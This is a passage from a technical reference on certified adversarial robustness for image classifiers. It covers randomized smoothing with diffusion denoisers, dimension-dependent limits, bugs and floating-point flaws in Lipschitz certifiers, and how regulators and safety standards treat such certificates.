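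In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, so their training covers a wide range of noise levels. The researchers picked the step whose noise level matched σ, ran the model once and classified the result. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needed further training.

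Denoising in a single step gives blurry pictures that stay faithful to the original. Running all the steps of the standard process gives sharper pictures, but with invented details that sometimes belong to another class. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helps. At σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier recognised 72.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images denoised by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1 per cent for a denoiser trained only at that noise level.

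Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show how the choice of σ matters:

| Noise σ | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified at 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the limit of 10,000 votes per image, which caps the radius at 0.80 for σ = 0.25 and 1.60 for σ = 0.5. More noise raises this cap but destroys more of the picture, so accuracy at small radii falls.

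When the noise is heavy, even a single denoising step can produce a picture of the wrong thing. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, trained the classifier further using only the denoised pictures it still assigned to the correct class. They changed 1 per cent of its parameters, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2 rose from 29.5 to 39.4 per cent.

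In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) instead trained the classifier on especially misleading pictures. They used gradient steps, much as in PGD, to find noise that led the denoiser to produce such pictures.

### Results and cost per image

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) avoid the separate denoiser in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They train one network to represent an image nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then train it to classify noisy images directly. Each vote therefore takes one run of a single, smaller network.

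These are certified accuracies on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Images tested | Votes per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 500 | 100,000 | 110 s |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 4 min |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 500 | 100,000 | 101 s |
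| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 100 | 10,000 | not given |

The times come from different graphics processors. Lei and colleagues measured the time for Carlini and colleagues' method, using a smaller classifier. A faster version of Lei and colleagues' own network, tested with 10,000 votes, took 6 seconds per image and certified 45.2 per cent of images at a radius of 1. They also measured over 52 minutes per image for a method that runs the diffusion model through several steps for every vote.

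The CIFAR-10 radii are smaller:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 15 s |
| Carlini and colleagues, classifier trained further | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% | 52 s |
| Lei and colleagues | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% | 16 s |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% | not given |

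Each figure is for the noise level σ that worked best at that radius, so a row can combine results from several classifiers. A real system would have to choose one σ and accept lower accuracy at some radii.

Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest ImageNet figures in the table, but they used only 100 test images, so each figure could be off by almost ten points. The classifier also makes a large difference. Carlini and colleagues' method certified 54.3 per cent at a radius of 1 with their own classifier, but only 41.4 per cent when Lei and colleagues reran it with a less accurate one. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 53.0 per cent at a radius of 1.5, while the best rerun by Lei and colleagues, again with a different classifier, gave 28.2. Some of the apparent progress between papers therefore comes from better classifiers.

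Smoothing still certifies far more than deterministic methods at these radii. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the best network with a limited Lipschitz constant reached 22.4 per cent certified accuracy. Even so, a perturbation of length 2, spread evenly over an ImageNet crop, changes each value by only 1.3 grey levels.

### The limit set by dimension

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers an ℓ∞ ball only up to a radius of R/√d, where d is the number of input values. For smoothing, the certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore

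σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d.

If the program knows only the vote shares, it can't use normally distributed noise to prove a radius larger than R. Any perturbation longer than R, including one towards a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, changes the label of some flat-boundary classifier with the same vote shares.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the formula gives an ℓ∞ radius of 5.4 grey levels on CIFAR-10 but only 0.76 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, this is large enough for smoothing to compete with other methods. The 65.5 per cent certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues reported at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also holds at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, where the best bound-propagation network in the earlier table reached 66.04 per cent. But certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, well above the largest in the CIFAR-10 table.

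On ImageNet, a proof that covers the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With p = 0.99, the noise in each value would need a standard deviation σ of 2.6, which is 2.6 times the whole range from black to white.

Other kinds of noise seem at first to avoid the problem. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, list certificates for several distributions. One of them has a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), where z is the noise and λ sets its scale, and its certified ℓ∞ radius is

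λ · log(1/(2(1 − p))).

This formula doesn't contain d, but the largest change the noise makes to any value is typically about dλ. Certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.99 requires λ = 0.008, so the largest change is about 25 times the whole pixel range. Normally distributed noise needs a standard deviation of only 0.75 for the same certificate.

Three groups proved in 2020 that this is a general limit. Kumar and colleagues showed that when the noise is drawn independently for each value from one of a broad class of distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Blum and colleagues showed that for any noise distribution, the noise in nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to √d to certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius. Yang, Duan and colleagues proved a similar limit for certificates that use only vote shares. These theorems apply to guarantees that hold for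 every possible f, so they don't rule out larger certificates based on additional facts about a particular network.

They also don't show that the required noise always makes a picture unrecognisable. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Suppose the same picture is stored with four times the width and height. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of 4, so σ can be four times as large. Since √d is also four times as large, the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

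Current classifiers seem to get only part of this benefit. ImageNet crops have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so the ℓ2 radius would have to be seven times as large to give the same ℓ∞ radius. In the tables, certified accuracy is about 65 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on ImageNet, so the radius only doubles. The comparison is rough because the tasks and classifiers differ.

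### Getting more from the same votes

Setting R = σΦ⁻¹(p) assumes that every vote not cast for A might go to a single rival. The more general formula uses an upper limit q on the probability of the runner-up:

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If A has probability 0.6 and no other class has more than 0.1, the radius is 0.77σ instead of 0.25σ. This formula requires limits that hold for all classes at once. The standard correction divides the permitted failure probability equally among the classes, which makes the limits looser when there are 1,000 of them. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a method that typically corrects for the equivalent of only three to five classes on ImageNet. It requires no extra runs of the network and keeps the full guarantee.

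A larger change is to choose σ separately for each image, since some images tolerate more noise than others. Doing this directly is unsafe because a perturbation might change the choice of σ as well as the votes. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve this with two voting classifiers. The first chooses σ from a short list and certifies that the choice stays the same within some radius. The second uses that σ to classify the image and certifies the label within another radius. The whole system is certified within the smaller of the two radii. Each certificate may fail with probability α/2, so the combined failure probability is still at most α.

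At a radius of 0.75 on CIFAR-10, this method certified 20.0 per cent more images, in relative terms, than earlier methods with input-dependent noise. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the gain was 17.1 per cent. The method needs about 60 per cent more computation than ordinary smoothing to classify an image.

Hong and colleagues add noise with a separate standard deviation for each value in an image. If these are fixed in advance, dividing each value by its standard deviation turns the problem into ordinary smoothing, so the guarantee still holds. The certified region is a stretched ball that extends farther in the directions with more noise. The radius of the largest ordinary ℓ2 ball inside it depends on the smallest standard deviation, so adding noise to unimportant pixels doesn't by itself enlarge that ball. If a network chooses the noise for each image, the proof must also account for attacks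 that change that choice, which Hong and colleagues do with a separate argument.

### Replacing the votes with a formula

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* avoids most runs of the network by estimating the votes. It treats all layers but the last as a linear function near x, so the noise's effect on the scores is easy to compute. It then draws samples from a simple distribution over class probabilities instead of running the network on noisy images. Certification is nearly ten times as fast on ordinary hardware and up to 494 times as fast on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

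The paper claims a formal guarantee, but its confidence limit covers only the error from sampling the simplified distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. This difference could be large, because the linear approximation assumes that the noise is small. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14, which is roughly 200 times the distance within which the earlier ResNet-56 lost its whole margin. The certificate is therefore weaker than an ordinary smoothing certificate unless someone bounds the approximation error.

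### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some systems count votes only from noisy copies that satisfy a condition, for example that f is confident or that the copy belongs to a set of plausible inputs. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that this can invalidate the certificate. If a system discards nine copies in ten and f labels 90 per cent of the rest A, only 9 per cent of all copies are both kept and labelled A. The smoothing proof applies to the 9 per cent, because the share of copies the system keeps can change when the input moves.

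In the simplest example from Khilji and colleagues, the input is a single number, the noise has σ = 1, and the system keeps a noisy copy only if it is below −1 (class 0) or above 1 (class 1). At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6 per cent of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. They also found label changes inside the claimed radii of a published system that discards low-confidence votes.

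The usual radius stays valid if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its members. For any other fixed set, the program can calculate the shares out of all copies, including the discarded ones, and use them in the general formula. In the example, this gives exactly 0.1. The correction needs no extra runs of the network and keeps the full guarantee, though the certified radius may be small when the system discards most copies. A denoiser doesn't cause this problem, because it alters every copy but discards none.

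Their theorems also allow noise confined to a flat set with fewer dimensions than the input space, but the certificate then covers only perturbations within that set. Shamir and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations point mostly away from the surface on which natural images lie, so a certificate restricted to a flat approximation of that surface would not cover most of them.

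## What a certificate establishes and what it leaves open

A valid certificate shows that a classifier gives the same label throughout the ε-ball around one input. Concluding that the classifier is safe to rely on requires four further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence: that the label is right, that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, that the deployed program computes the function in the proof, and that changes to inputs during use will fall inside the ball.

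### A stable label can be wrong

Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong about all nearby images. Proving that a label is correct would require access to the true label while the model is running, and no current method comes close to that. Certified accuracy excludes these cases only because researchers know the true labels of their test images, which a user of the model does not.

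In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show how often this happens. They used Lipschitz constants to certify three small networks, each on 10,000 test images. Fashion MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Images and ℓ2 radius | Certified, whatever the label | Certified and correct | Share of certificates with a wrong label |
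|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22% |

A certified label can be wrong, but a certificate is some evidence that the label is right, because large margins and correct labels tend to go together. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified about 78 per cent of the certified images and about 40 per cent of the others. A label may also be right for the original image and wrong elsewhere in the ball, as with the MNIST digits that people relabelled.

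### From tested inputs to new ones

A certificate for a test image doesn't cover images that arrive later. To address this, a system can certify each image as it arrives and reject those that fail, as the detector based on Lipschitz margins does. This works with any valid certificate, because if an attacker has moved an image by no more than ε, the original lies inside the certified ball around the altered version and gets the same label.

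The alternative is to estimate how many future inputs would pass. If s of m test images pass, and future images come independently from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − ψ the share of future images that would pass is at least

s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m)).

For 99.9 per cent confidence, the amount subtracted from the measured accuracy is 2 percentage points with 10,000 test images and almost 9 points with 500. Hu and colleagues' certified accuracy of 73.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 therefore implies at least 71.2 per cent for new images of the same kind. Zhou and colleagues apply this inequality to language models, but their certificates cover random changes to a prompt instead of worst-case ones. They multiply the result by 1 − φ, where φ is the failure rate that each certificate allows. *Get Global Guarantees* also proposes a guarantee for the whole source of inputs. It uses hypothesis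 tests and also concerns the average case.

All such estimates fail if the source changes, for instance when a network trained on camera images of summer roads is used in snow. Each estimate also applies to only one trained network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. All ten had about 99.4 per cent accuracy. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, less than two grey levels, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3 per cent of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

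Le and Cao then asked whether a network with a high score on 50 of the images also had a high score on the other 50. It did on MNIST, but on Mars photographs the correlation was as low as 0.31. They conclude that published improvements of 2 to 10 points may be luck. Their networks had ordinary training, so the scores of networks trained for certification may vary much less. The variation doesn't invalidate any individual proof, but a company that retrains its network has to certify it again, even if the accuracy is unchanged.

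Certifying every incoming image is practical with a Lipschitz certificate but not with randomized smoothing, which needs thousands of runs per image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of those runs with a cheap substitute:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images.
2. Add noise to each of them once more, run the network once and record its score for the predicted class. The substitute approves an image if this score is above a threshold λ.
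3. Choose the lowest λ at which the substitute approves very few of the images that the full certificate rejected.
4. For each new image, find the label by a vote of 50 noisy copies and run the substitute once.

The method guarantees that, on average, at most a share α of new inputs will both have their label changed and get approved, whichever perturbations an attacker chooses within the radius r. To allow for the attacker, step 3 needs a stricter limit than α. This limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), which is also the formula for how far a vote can fall in ordinary smoothing. With α = 5 per cent, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the limit is 2.7 per cent, which allows 12 wrongly approved images out of 500. At r = 0.5 it allows one. At r = 0.75 the limit is below one in a thousand, so 500 images are too few to justify any approval.

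On ImageNet at r = 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1 per cent of images with 2,000 runs each, and the substitute approved 56.1 per cent with 51 runs. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3 per cent. If the system uses the full certificate whenever the substitute does not approve an image, it approves 72.4 per cent with an average of 829 runs.

The permitted 5 per cent is a share of all inputs, so if the method approves 56 per cent of them, as many as one approval in eleven could be false under the worst attack. The guarantee is also an average over classes, so false approvals may be more common in some classes than in others. An attacker who can choose which photographs to submit could concentrate on those classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that can tolerate a bounded error rate, such as auditing large datasets.

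### Errors in the certifier

Even if a proof is correct, a bug in the program that applies it can make the certificate wrong. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in Leino and colleagues' published certifier, which uses Lipschitz constants.

The most serious flaw was in how the program estimates the largest factor by which a matrix M stretches any vector. It uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM until the vector points in the direction that M stretches most. After each multiplication, the program divides the vector by its length plus 0.000000001, which is added to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are tiny, this added number is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks at every step and the program reports a stretching factor that is far too small.

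To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. These changes cancel in a ReLU network, so the network's labels and true sensitivity stayed essentially the same. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, which is a change of about 14 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

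Another flaw made the program certify at every radius any input whose class scores were all equal, even though such an input lies on a decision boundary. The third flaw came from rounding, which produced a Lipschitz constant of zero for a network with extremely small weights.

Fixing these bugs would not have been enough, because power iteration approaches the true factor from below. In the two-pixel network from the start of this reference, the first weight matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 3. Starting from the vector (1, 0), power iteration gives 2.236, then 2.984, then 2.9998. Stopping at any of these values underestimates the network's sensitivity and overstates the certified radius. Gram iteration approaches the factor from above. It adds up the squares of the matrix's entries and takes the appropriate root, then replaces the matrix M with MᵀM and repeats, which gives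 3.162, then 3.009, then 3.0001.

Tobler and colleagues built a certifier based on Gram iteration in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs that code meets its specification. On MNIST it certified 95.74 per cent of images, almost the same as the unverified program's 95.76 per cent. Computing the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

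Running an attack would have exposed the false 98.42 per cent result with much less effort. If certified accuracy is higher than empirical robust accuracy, either the certifier or the attack has a bug, so even a team that trusts its certifier has reason to attack the certified inputs.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

The Dafny certifier proves a property of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Deployed networks round after nearly every operation, usually to about seven significant digits. A Lipschitz bound normally overestimates a network's sensitivity, and the excess might be expected to absorb the rounding errors.

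Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on Tobler and colleagues' three networks. He found false certificates, but only for specially constructed inputs at radii of about two millionths or less. He found none for ordinary test images at the usual radii.

He then assumed that an attacker had supplied the weights. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost exactly cancel. But at the network's numerical precision, values near one million can only be stored in steps of 0.0625, so rounding erases the small differences that decide the class. The altered network still had 98.33 per cent accuracy and 9,549 certified images, but at least 24 of those images had an adversarial example within the certified radius.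 On CIFAR-10, the same method falsified 7.9 per cent of the certificates.

To account for rounding, Murray calculates the largest error it could cause anywhere in the ball and requires a margin that covers this error as well. Certified accuracy falls from 95.40 to 95.17 per cent on MNIST and from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent on CIFAR-10, though measuring the actual errors with a more precise calculation raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52 per cent. If the network itself runs with about sixteen digits of precision, the guarantee does not lower certified accuracy on any of the image networks.

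The order of operations matters too. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The answer is 1 if the computer does the subtraction first, or if it uses the 64-bit format. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums as hidden switches in an MNIST network. One of their networks had 98.11 per cent accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit.

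Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, including relatives of α,β-CROWN, on these networks. All eight missed the switch that depends on precision and the best-hidden of three switches that depend on the order of addition. That last switch never activated in any of the eight software and hardware settings they tried, but verification still has to account for the possibility that it could. They conclude that a proof has to cover the environment in which the network will run.

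These failures required someone to tamper with the weights. If a team trained its own network, rounding is unlikely to invalidate a certificate at the usual radii, though the team still needs a certifier without bugs. A buyer who downloads a network with a certificate attached has less assurance, and should at least recompute the certificate for the arithmetic their own machines use.

### Rotation, lighting and camera movement

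Faded road signs, tilted cameras and fog can change every pixel by far more than 8 grey levels, so the usual certificates don't cover these changes. But each change can be described by a few numbers, which makes them much less varied than arbitrary changes to every pixel, and a proof can use this restriction.

The simplest case is a brightness change, which adds the same number b to every pixel value. In the two-pixel network, the margin is then 0.2 − 2b as long as both units stay on. The label stays the same until the image is 0.1 brighter, about 25 grey levels, and no amount of darkening changes it. On the same network, a certificate for arbitrary ℓ∞ changes covers changes of only up to 4 levels.

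Smoothing benefits even more, because the program can draw one random brightness change for each copy of the image instead of adding separate noise to every pixel. If the program doesn't clip the resulting values to the legal range, the standard proof applies with one dimension instead of thousands. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the winning class gets 99 per cent of the votes, the proof covers brightness changes of up to 0.47 of the pixel range, or 119 grey levels. Ordinary smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation of about 11 times the pixel range to cover a change of that size on a CIFAR-10 image.

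Rotation is harder, because each pixel of the rotated image is a blend of several original ones. One approach divides the angles into short intervals, calculates the range of values each pixel can take within an interval, and gives these ranges to an ordinary verifier. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, steps of 0.1 degrees require 600 proofs per image. Within one step, a pixel at the middle of a CIFAR-10 image's edge moves by at most 0.014 of a pixel from its position at the centre of the interval. At a sharp border between black and white, this changes its value by up to 3.6 grey levels, which is more than the smaller customary radius of 2.

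Smoothing over random angles avoids these boxes but has to account for the blending, because rotating a stored image twice doesn't give quite the same picture as rotating it once by the total angle. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports a certified accuracy of 30.4 per cent on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees. An ordinary ImageNet network kept about the same accuracy when Engstrom and colleagues tested it on a grid of angles, but those tests don't rule out errors at the angles in between.

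When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more in the picture than distant ones. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 10 centimetres, an object 5 metres away shifts by 20 pixels and one 50 metres away by only 2. The movement also reveals parts of the background that the first picture didn't show. A proof therefore needs a three-dimensional model of the scene, and it is only as reliable as that model.

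### What standards and regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The article sets no norm, radius or pass mark and doesn't require proof. A certificate could serve as evidence for part of the duty, but providers must also deal with faults, poisoned training data and other attacks. The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until, at the latest, December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

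The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys ways to assess robustness, and the second, from 2023, describes how to assess it with formal methods. A certificate is the kind of evidence the second part is about. But the standard only gives a methodology, so the user still has to decide which input changes matter and how much robustness is enough.

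In the non-binding report *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe a joint project of EASA, the European aviation safety agency, and the company Daedalean. Their example is a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. They call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the network is moved from the development computer to the one on board. By that standard, a certificate for the exact-arithmetic network is incomplete until someone shows that it also holds for the version in the aircraft. They also want the system to monitor whether its inputs still resemble the data it was built for, since guarantees about new inputs depend on that resemblance.

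EASA and Collins Aerospace's 2023 report on formal methods uses a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Because the network outputs a number instead of a label, robustness means that a small change in the sensor readings changes the estimate only slightly. A proof would establish this for agreed limits on both changes. Engineers can derive the limit on the readings from the sensor's known error, which is much harder to do for a photograph.

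AMLAS, a method for building a safety case, starts from the hazards of a particular system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a stop-sign detector. The car needs time to brake, so the detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of video frames. The researchers turn this and two related requirements into a minimum score for the network, then require the same score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

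AMLAS accepts formal proofs alongside tests, but developers have to justify that the proved property represents what the safety requirement means, and that the model in the proof represents the real network and its surroundings. For a requirement about driving in fog, a certificate for pixel changes of 2/255 might meet the second condition but would do little to meet the first, because fog isn't a small pixel change. Paterson and colleagues suggest describing fog with a single number for its density and proving that no label changes while the density is below some level. If that level is higher than the density of any fog the car will normally meet, the proof supports the requirement directly, provided that the simulated fog is realistic.

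### Whether certificates are worth their cost

Better attacks have defeated many other defences, but they can't overturn a correct proof, which is the strongest reason to use certificates. A system can also use certificates to choose which individual inputs to refuse, which it can't do with an average from a test set. The program that checks a Lipschitz certificate is also small enough for people to verify completely.

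On ImageNet, however, networks with a limited Lipschitz constant lose much of their ordinary accuracy in exchange for protection against changes that average a tenth of a grey level per value. Most systems will encounter ordinary errors far more often than attacks of that size. Zargarbashi and colleagues consider it wasteful to run a computationally intensive certificate on every input when most inputs are unaltered. *Get Global Guarantees* argues that formal verification often leaves out much of the real range of perturbations.

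Which argument is stronger depends mainly on whether anyone can say in advance which changes matter. For a bearing sensor with a known error, or a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, engineers can specify every relevant change and prove something about all of them. A malware detector faces people who search for its weaknesses, so a proof is valuable there too if it covers the edits they can make. The makers of a stop sign detector would probably prevent more accidents by collecting another thousand foggy photographs than by certifying the ones they have at a radius of 36/255.
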